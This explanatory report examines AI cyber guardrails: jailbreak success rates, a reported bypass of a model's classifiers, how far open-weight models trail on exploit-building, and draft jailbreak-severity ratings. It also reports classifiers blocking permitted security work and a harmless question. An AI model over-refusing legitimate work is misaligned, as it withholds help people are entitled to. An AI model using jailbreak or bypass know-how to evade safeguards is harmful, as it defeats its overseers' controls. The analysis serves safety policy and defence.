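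The result is different when the outputs are refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. On a separate test, the share of harmful requests that the models answered fell to zero, from 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. Both models already refused most of these requests before the training, so there was little room for improvement. Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 68.6% to 63.1%, but Qwen's barely changed.

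Distillation can pass refusals from a stronger model to another model if the training data contains enough of them. A developer that keeps only the stronger model's useful answers, such as worked solutions to maths problems, will probably have to add refusals separately.

### Refusing a test set and resisting attacks

A model with copied refusal behaviour may refuse plainly worded harmful requests but comply when someone disguises the request or fine-tunes the model again. Three of the studies measured both.

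| Model | Plainly worded harmful requests answered | Result of a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 256 reasons for refusing | 2% to 6% | Answered 8% to 29% on four jailbreak-style benchmarks |
| Dolphin Llama 3.1 8B, after ROSI | 0% | DAN jailbreaks succeeded 82.3% of the time |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model, with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | Answered 85.7% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples |

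ROSI raised the Dolphin model's refusal rate from 65.8% to 100% on a set of 550 harmful requests, but the success rate of DAN jailbreaks fell only from 90.3% to 82.3%. After ROSI, the model also still gave harmful replies to 14.3% of the undisguised requests in another test set. Part of the difference from the first test could come from the scoring, because the two tests used different judges.

ROSI did more for models that still had their safety training. In Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 52.7% to 6.7%. But the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 93.7% to 61.5%, even though the model refused 99.6% of ordinary harmful requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues say the method shouldn't be used on its own as a defence against jailbreaks.

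Extra refusal training also gave little lasting protection against further fine-tuning. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples answered no harmful requests at first, but after training on 100 harmless examples it answered 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary chat model after the same training. The version trained on GPT-4o's 10,000 refusals answered 59.6%. Even the larger set didn't help Qwen, which answered 67.5% after the harmless fine-tuning, compared with 63.6% without any extra safety training.

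Resistance to attack probably takes much longer to copy than refusals do, because attackers adapt to each new system and developers still have to find out where the copied refusals fail. None of these studies measured how long it would take to match another model's resistance to new jailbreaks. The nearest figure is the roughly three weeks Anthropic needed to replace Fable 5's cyber classifier, but Anthropic already had a working classifier, its training data and a known bypass to stop.

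## How soon do models without the guardrails reach the guarded capability?

Fable 5's guardrails keep an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model can do the same work. Researchers can estimate when that will happen by giving weaker models the tasks that made a restricted model famous, or by tracking how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores.

### A flaw that eight models found

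When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that the model had found and built a working exploit for without human help. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, then tested whether much cheaper models could also find the flaw.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave eight small or open-weight models the function that contained the flaw and some context about where its input came from. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

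The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, which Anthropic had also publicised. Only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained it, and Kimi K2 came close.

After Fort published these results, a reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran most of the models on both versions, up to three times each.

| Model | Runs that correctly called the fixed FreeBSD code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
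|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not tested | C+ |

In total, the models flagged the flawed code in all 20 runs and the fixed code in 13 of 19. A program that labelled all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test. False alarms matter even more in a full scan. If a project has 10,000 functions and five flaws, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 500 mistaken reports.

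The prompts also made the task easier. Mythos Preview had started from a whole project, whereas the models Fort tested were given the right function and often told what to consider. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt pointed to the kind of arithmetic problem involved. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on what these models would do in a fully autonomous search.

### What a harness could supply

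Fort replies that a good harness would supply this context by narrowing the search, then filter out false alarms. He notes that Anthropic's own harness ranked files by how promising they looked and checked the model's findings. The argument is reasonable, but his experiment didn't include a harness, so it couldn't show that one would find the right code. AISLE later reported rediscovering the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models in its own harness, but made no such claim about the OpenBSD flaw.

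AISLE sells a system of this kind, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, from June 2026, is openly promotional but cites public records. AISLE found 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three releases of the encryption software OpenSSL. It also found three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there. Fort doesn't say which model found each flaw, and AISLE has used Anthropic's models among others. The record shows a specialised company can find serious flaws without Mythos, but not how much an open-weight model contributes.

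Other companies got conflicting results when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave tools and the relevant files, but no hints, to models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when told which function to examine. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security, using a different harness, got Opus 4.6 to find the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Whether a model appears capable can therefore depend on how the tester sets it up.

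Holding the harness fixed and changing the model is a better test of Fort's claim. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini did this in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, using eight models and the harness that their company, Hacktron, uses for security reviews. The models looked for 15 flaws in a small web application whose maintainers had published the fixes only after the models' training ended. The researchers found that open-weight models narrowly trailed the best closed ones. Hacktron has a commercial interest because it sells these reviews, and one small application can't represent an operating system or a browser.

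Most of this evidence concerns finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Fort asked his models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers were often plausible. But nobody tested them, and none of the models proposed Mythos Preview's way around the main technical obstacle. Fort thinks this may be where Mythos was ahead. Cloudflare reached a similar view after its tests, in which other models found many of the bugs but didn't chain them into attacks.

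### The Amazon findings retested

Amazon's report on Fable 5 raised the same question in June. The company's researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. If weaker models could do the same, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

Anthropic retested the findings on other models and reports that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. These were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

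Anthropic ran this test in its own defence, after the report led the US government to restrict access to Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much context it received. Fort's experiment shows how much context can matter, since a model given the right piece of code has a far easier job than one that must search for it. CAISI's favourable assessment, as Anthropic relays it, covered the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, not whether weaker models could match the findings.

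The retest is still believable. The demonstration seems to have been easy enough for Haiku 4.5, a small model from an older generation, and Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by making a false claim that Amazon and the government could check.

### One result and a whole class of tasks

Suppose a strong model can build exploits for 80 of 100 flaws and a weak model for only eight of them. If someone publishes one of the strong model's successes and it is among those eight, the weak model will match the strong one on that flaw. But an attacker who needs an exploit for a particular flaw would be ten times more likely to get it from the strong model.

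The Amazon demonstration is also an unrepresentative sample of Fable 5's abilities. It got past classifiers that Anthropic had designed to block the most dangerous work first, so it was probably easier than most of what they block. Opus 4.8, for example, reproduced the demonstration, but in Anthropic's tests without safeguards it built full exploits from Firefox flaws only about a tenth as often as Mythos 5.

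Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks scores capability gain and breadth separately. Capability gain is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works for. The retest is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little capability gain. To find out how much the bypass could have given them, testers would have to try it on many tasks and run the weaker models on the same ones.

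Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent security patches and asked it to write exploits for the flaws they fixed. The model built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and full attacks from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows. Anthropic's public models, with safeguards off, could also build some exploits, but fewer. Comparing only the successes would have hidden that difference.

### How far behind open-weight models are

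Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it. This measures the delay at a level open models have already reached, so it doesn't show how long they need to catch the current leader. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 already scored 60.

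| Measured by | Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, bases its general figure on an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month lag in May was an average since January 2026. It corresponded to eight points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

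UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability below that of Opus 4.8.

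The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the gap has since widened, because the two organisations used different tests and the newer figure is for a later model, GLM-5.3. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index.

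Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. Part of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly during private tests. UK AISI used its own tasks, so this correction may not apply to its figures.

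### From a lag to a date

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, models without the guardrails would reach the same capability between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. Epoch AI's newer cyber figure narrows this to between early December and early January. If the general lag is nearly eight months rather than four, the date would be around February 2027.

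This calculation assumes that Mythos 5 was an ordinary step forward that open-weight developers can repeat at their usual pace. UK AISI warned that its lag figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far ahead of GLM-5.2 on the simulated network.

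The estimate also assumes that companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model's safety and security. That delay made little difference to the estimate, but a company that withheld its weights altogether would make the lag much longer.

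Mythos Preview provides a partial check, since open-weight models have had longer to catch up with it. In June, a senior UK AISI official said that open-weight models might soon have similar cyber abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not reach that level. UK AISI and CAISI found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

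GLM-5.3 came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and concluded that it was strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview was. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's exploit benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

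Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricting access to such models, so it had reason to emphasise these results. But Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build serious exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The result for six releases can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 successes from 18 Firefox patches, because a release can contain many fixes and an attacker needs only one that works.

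Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 was further behind. If Epoch AI's index counts back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed only 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model may fail on flaws that nobody has written about.

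GLM-5.3's weights became available a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the delay before an open-weight model performed comparably on ExploitBench fell within UK AISI's range. The same delay after Mythos 5's release would have ended around the end of October 2026. But these exploit tests compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, so they don't show that open-weight models had caught up with the stronger model by then.

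GLM-5.3 did reach Mythos 5's level in a less demanding area. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, higher than Fable 5. But tests that use known vulnerabilities don't distinguish well between models. Even Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos 5 on the one Anthropic ran.

Closed models had also improved by November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's general index. An open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 would make the capability behind Fable 5's guardrails available elsewhere, even if it remained well behind the newest closed models.

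### Distillation as a shortcut

A developer can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model, but it's hard to establish whether one company has distilled another's model without permission.

Researchers have suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. That could explain its rapid progress, but so could better training methods. Even if GLM-5.2's answers resembled Claude's, that wouldn't prove distillation, because chatbot text from the internet can enter any model's training data.

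Closed developers can detect distillation more easily because they see who sends unusually large or systematic sets of requests. But their logs record only what someone collected. To measure how many months distillation saved, a researcher would need to compare versions of the new model trained with and without the collected answers, and outsiders rarely have both. The developers that accuse other companies of distillation also compete with them.

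Guardrails may reduce what another company can learn through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Fable 5's classifier sends a request for an exploit to Opus 4.8, anyone collecting the answers gets at best Opus 4.8's work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. A model could learn much of ordinary programming from a guarded model's answers while seeing few examples of the work that the guardrails block.

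The protection is probably incomplete. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to build exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Another company could distil some of those general skills from harmless answers, then train its own model on security tasks. Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments, which requires no answers from a competitor's model.

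If guardrails slow distillation, open-weight models should lag further behind on guarded abilities than on others. Epoch AI's figures fit this pattern, with a lag of about four months in general and six to seven on cyber tasks. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, a skill developers have no reason to guard.

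## What can guardrails contain, and for how long?

A guardrail only stops people who have to go through it. Someone using the Claude app faces every layer Anthropic has built, while someone running their own copy of a model can delete the software around it. The table shows which layers still constrain four kinds of people who might misuse a model. An API customer here is anyone whose own software calls the model without going through a chat product.

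| Layer | User of the public product | API customer | Host running open weights | Thief with stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer's classifiers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| System prompt and harness | Yes | Only text that the company has locked | No | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, though fine-tuning can weaken them | Until someone changes the weights | Until someone changes the weights |
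| Knowledge left out of training | Yes, unless the user supplies it | Yes, unless the customer supplies it | Until someone supplies it or trains it back in | Until someone supplies it or trains it back in |
| Log review | Yes, but after the answer | Yes, but after the answer | No | No |

API customers write their own system prompt and wrapper code, so neither constrains them unless the company locks part of the prompt, as xAI did for Grok 4 Fast. The model's trained refusals still apply, but a customer who can fine-tune the model through the company's service may be able to weaken those refusals.

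A host can add classifiers and account checks to an open-weight model. These constrain the host's customers, but the host can remove them at any time. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, argues that companies hosting an open-weight model want reasonable alignment built in by default. Built-in alignment helps a responsible host, but a hostile host can remove the model's refusals in minutes.

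Someone who steals a model's weights can run them without guardrails, just as the host of an open-weight model can, but the stolen model's developer never intended to release it without the surrounding software. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* points out that Fable 5 without its safeguards has the same hacking abilities as Mythos. Anyone who stole the weights would therefore get the abilities that its classifiers block. The developer of an open-weight model at least knows in advance that people will run it without guardrails, and can test it that way before release.

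Only trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge constrain someone who hosts the model or steals its weights, because both are part of the weights. Adding missing knowledge is usually harder than removing refusals. But leaving knowledge out of training works better for hazardous biology than for hacking, because Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits came from general skill at coding and reasoning, which developers want to keep.

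Refusing users' requests also doesn't limit what an agent does on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing, which restricts what a running model can access, as a separate control.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department restricting foreign nationals' access to both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

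The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company believed the cause was a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, which it later identified as the one Amazon's researchers had found. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak and misuse the models.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also said other departments hadn't reviewed the order because the law didn't require them to.

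The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, came back first, presumably because only known organisations could use it.

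It's doubtful that export law covers the use of a hosted model. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user never sees the model's weights, though handing them over probably would count as releasing the technology.

The government could reply that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software from the relevant provision, even though people can, with a lot of work, reconstruct its source code. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

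Whatever the courts decide, the suspension worked because Anthropic controlled every authorised copy of the models. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Does one bypass mean that containment has failed?

Officials acted as though it did, at least for a model this capable. Their letter gave no details, so outsiders can only infer what standard they applied. A strict standard is reasonable because a bypass that researchers find within days of release suggests that others exist, and fixing the classifier afterwards can't undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

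But requiring guardrails that no one can ever bypass would block almost every advanced model. Anthropic made this objection on the day of the order, and independent testing supports it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with most of the leading developers, Davies reports that the team broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, though this took more and more effort. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

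The government didn't wait for perfect guardrails either. It lifted the controls while Anthropic still maintained that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. Either officials had never required full resistance, or they dropped that requirement.

Anthropic aimed to make most bypasses narrow and universal ones very expensive, while monitoring use closely enough to catch any that succeeded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives some evidence on the cost, based on running the same attacks on four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every area tested, and $24 for cyber alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

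That is a large difference, but $14,000 is not much for a ransomware gang, let alone a government. The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak that AI Frontiers describes also shows that withstanding one set of tests doesn't make a model immune. Whoever discovers a technique bears most of the cost. Once they share it, other people can use it for very little money until the developer blocks it.

Monitoring matters because attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. Its November 2026 figures were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini and a 25% chance against Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests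 are much harder to get through than others. However, iAfrica reports that the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

An attacker who needs 20 attempts leaves 20 records, and a developer that notices the pattern can close the account before the attacker succeeds, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts. Outsiders can check this monitoring less than any other part of Anthropic's strategy, because only the company, and sometimes its customers, can see the logs.

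### When a weaker model gives the same help

Critics of the June order argued that guardrails on one company's model matter little if attackers can use another. Immersive Labs' *Fable 5 is back* argues that the behaviour that alarmed officials was already widely available. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the engineer Jeff Crume points out that some developers will add guardrails and others won't. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach.

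These arguments depend on the risk that a bypass adds:

*added risk = harm possible with the bypass − harm possible without it*

If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the two terms are nearly equal and the bypass adds little. Anthropic makes this argument in its retest of the Amazon findings, and the most important model for it is Kimi K2.7. Anthropic could tighten the safeguards on its own models and OpenAI could do the same for GPT-5.5, but nobody can withdraw Kimi K2.7 because, as Techzine notes, it is openly available.

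Another model giving the same answer supports the argument only if the same attacker can use that model and get the answer about as reliably, with no more skill or money. A weak model that finds a flaw only after an expert has picked out the right function doesn't replace a strong model that would have found it for a novice.

It also fails for abilities that only the guarded model has, such as Mythos 5's skill at building full exploits. A jailbreak that unlocked this skill would add a great deal of risk, even if many weaker models could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. Immersive Labs accepts that this ability may deserve restrictions.

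Claims that an unguarded model has already caught up need careful checking. IBM describes the open-weight GLM-5.2 as on a par with Mythos on benchmarks, but UK AISI found it closer to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in its cyber tests.

How much guardrails on the strongest model can contain depends on whether the attacker could use another model instead. They mostly divert someone who wants an ordinary phishing email to a cheaper, less protected model. Someone who needs an exploit for a newly found browser flaw has to wait until another model can write one. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks put that delay at roughly four to seven months. Techzine expects unguarded Mythos-class models in "just a few years", which may be too optimistic about how long the protection will last.

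Anthropic has partly built this expiry date into its rules. In its July description of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic says it aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. This restriction should therefore loosen as other models improve.

But the argument can also justify a series of steps that are much riskier together than any single step. Suppose each company releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than its competitors'. Each release adds little risk, but after ten releases attackers can do far more than they could before the first.

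### Rating a jailbreak

After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic argued that without one, developers don't know which reports are most urgent and governments have no agreed point at which to act. The proposal has four criteria. Capability gain is how much new help the jailbreak gives an attacker, and breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill at using language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

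In Anthropic's July draft, the four scores add up to a provisional severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a model with guardrails write working exploits for many browser flaws, which no freely available model can do. The technique doesn't work for other tasks, such as writing ransomware, and each exploit takes an expert dozens of attempts. The researcher reports it privately to the developer. A month later, someone else publishes the technique with a script that automates the attempts. Five months after that, a new open-weight model can build the same exploits.

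| Criterion | After the private report | After publication | After the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | Zero |
| Breadth of capability gain | Medium | Medium | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full score | Not scored |

Publication makes the jailbreak much more urgent, although the model and its classifiers haven't changed. The open-weight release then cuts the rating to level 0. Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have been rated severe, but it would rate lower today because every vulnerability scanner can detect the flaw.

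A low rating can therefore mean that attackers no longer need the jailbreak, even though they are no less dangerous. In the invented case, browser users would be in more danger after the open-weight release than after the private report, because the release would let anyone build the exploits.

The criteria also help explain the disagreement in June. Officials may have been alarmed by how easy the reported bypass was, while Anthropic looked at what it produced. By Anthropic's account, the bypass took very little skill, so it would have scored high on ease of weaponisation. But if the company's retest is right, it would have scored zero on capability gain, and the other scores wouldn't count.

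Officials may also find the discoverability score less reassuring than a company does. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero, even though a foreign intelligence service could do that work. The June order cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, so officials had this kind of attacker in mind.

No one had adopted the draft as a working standard by November 2026, but the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of a framework with four very similar criteria. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kumari's *Explained* reports that it planned to test the framework on different jailbreaks and was taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

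The Forum's version scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, though Anthropic hadn't named it among the draft's first partners. But the Forum can't bind developers outside it, and Techzine doubts that Chinese companies would follow a framework led by American ones.

### What the guardrails cost

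Defenders lose the most from cyber guardrails, because much of their work looks like an attack. Under the July rules, Fable 5's classifiers aimed to block authorised penetration tests, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. They also blocked work for bug bounties and security assessments of industrial control systems. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work routinely, and says it blocks it until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests as a safety margin.

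Guardrails also inconvenience people with no interest in security, though less. Shortly after launch, a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The question worked normally soon afterwards.

The suspension in June cut off all of defenders' access to both models. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that dozens of security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. If attackers could get the same help from weaker models, as Anthropic claimed, taking Fable 5 away did little to hinder them, while defenders lost the best model they had.

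Monitoring reduces customers' privacy, and Anthropic concedes that keeping 30 days of their traffic harms its relations with them. A hospital that can't let an outside company store patient details, for example, may have to use a weaker model. Letting customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts reduces this problem, but someone still has to store and review the records.

Access is also unequal. In early June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to defenders, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argues that 200 organisations are too few to make much difference to the industry. Later that month the government approved a group of US organisations first, and partners abroad had to wait.

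### What vetted access adds

A classifier that reads only the text can't distinguish a maintainer from an intruder who types the same request. Unlike a wider safety margin, vetting can help distinguish them because it adds information about who is asking and whether they have permission to do the work.

Vetting also limits the damage when a guardrail fails. If one of 200 known organisations misuses a model, the developer knows whom to investigate and can withdraw its access, but someone using a free account under a false name can open another if the first is blocked. The government seems to have taken a similar view when it allowed Mythos 5 back for approved organisations before allowing Fable 5 back for the public.

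It has since encouraged other companies to start with vetted users. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and choose "trusted partners" for early access. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, limited its own launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. The process may be less voluntary than it sounds, since Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't take part, according to S&P Global.

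Vetting can fail if an attacker steals an approved account or an employee misuses legitimate access. It can't stop someone who has stolen the weights or who hosts an open-weight model. It also favours organisations that can complete an application over volunteers who maintain widely used software and may need the help just as much. Anthropic's tiers, for example, reserve exploit-writing for organisations.

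The main benefit of restricting access to a model is a head start for defenders, who can find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. With Mythos Preview, the head start lasted a little under five months, until the weights of GLM-5.3 became available. For about the first two of those months, only around 50 organisations were in the access programme.
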